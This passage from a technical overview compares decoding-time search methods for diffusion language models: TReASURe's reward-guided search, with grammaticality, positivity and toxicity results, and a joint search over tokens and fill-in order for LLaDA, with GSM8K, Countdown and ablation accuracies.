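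| Method | Model runs per step | Grammatical | Positive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 11.1 |
| TReASURe | 2 | 77.7 | 98.7 | 64.0 |
| TReASURe | 16 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

TReASURe's narrow search took 128 steps and best-of-16 took 1,000, so TReASURe used far fewer model runs. These step counts leave out scoring, however. With five candidates for each of two texts at each step, TReASURe needs about 1,280 reward scores per response, while best-of-16 needs 16. The same classifiers also guided the search and graded its results, so high scores do not guarantee good writing.

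#### Searching over order and tokens

*Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) describes a search method that doesn't use a reward model. The method tries different tokens and different orders for filling them in, and keeps the partial texts that are most likely under the diffusion model. To score newly filled tokens, it drafts the rest of the response, masks the new tokens again and measures how confidently the model predicts them.

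A score borrowed from left-to-right models, which uses only the tokens already filled in, worked badly. With three times the computation, a search over tokens with this score solved 8.5% of GSM8K problems and none of the Countdown puzzles. The joint search solved 79.8% of GSM8K and 26.2% of Countdown.

These are averages over mathematics, Countdown and programming for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model:

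| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most confident position first, no search | 34.3% |
| Left-to-right beam search with the new score | 37.1% |
| Joint search, scoring all filled blocks at once | 32.6% |
| Joint search, with future blocks masked during scoring | 33.9% |
| Joint search with the new score | 39.7% |

Fixing the order lowered performance by 2.6 points, while changing the score lowered it by 5.8 or 7.1. Choosing the order freely helped only when the score was suited to partly filled text.
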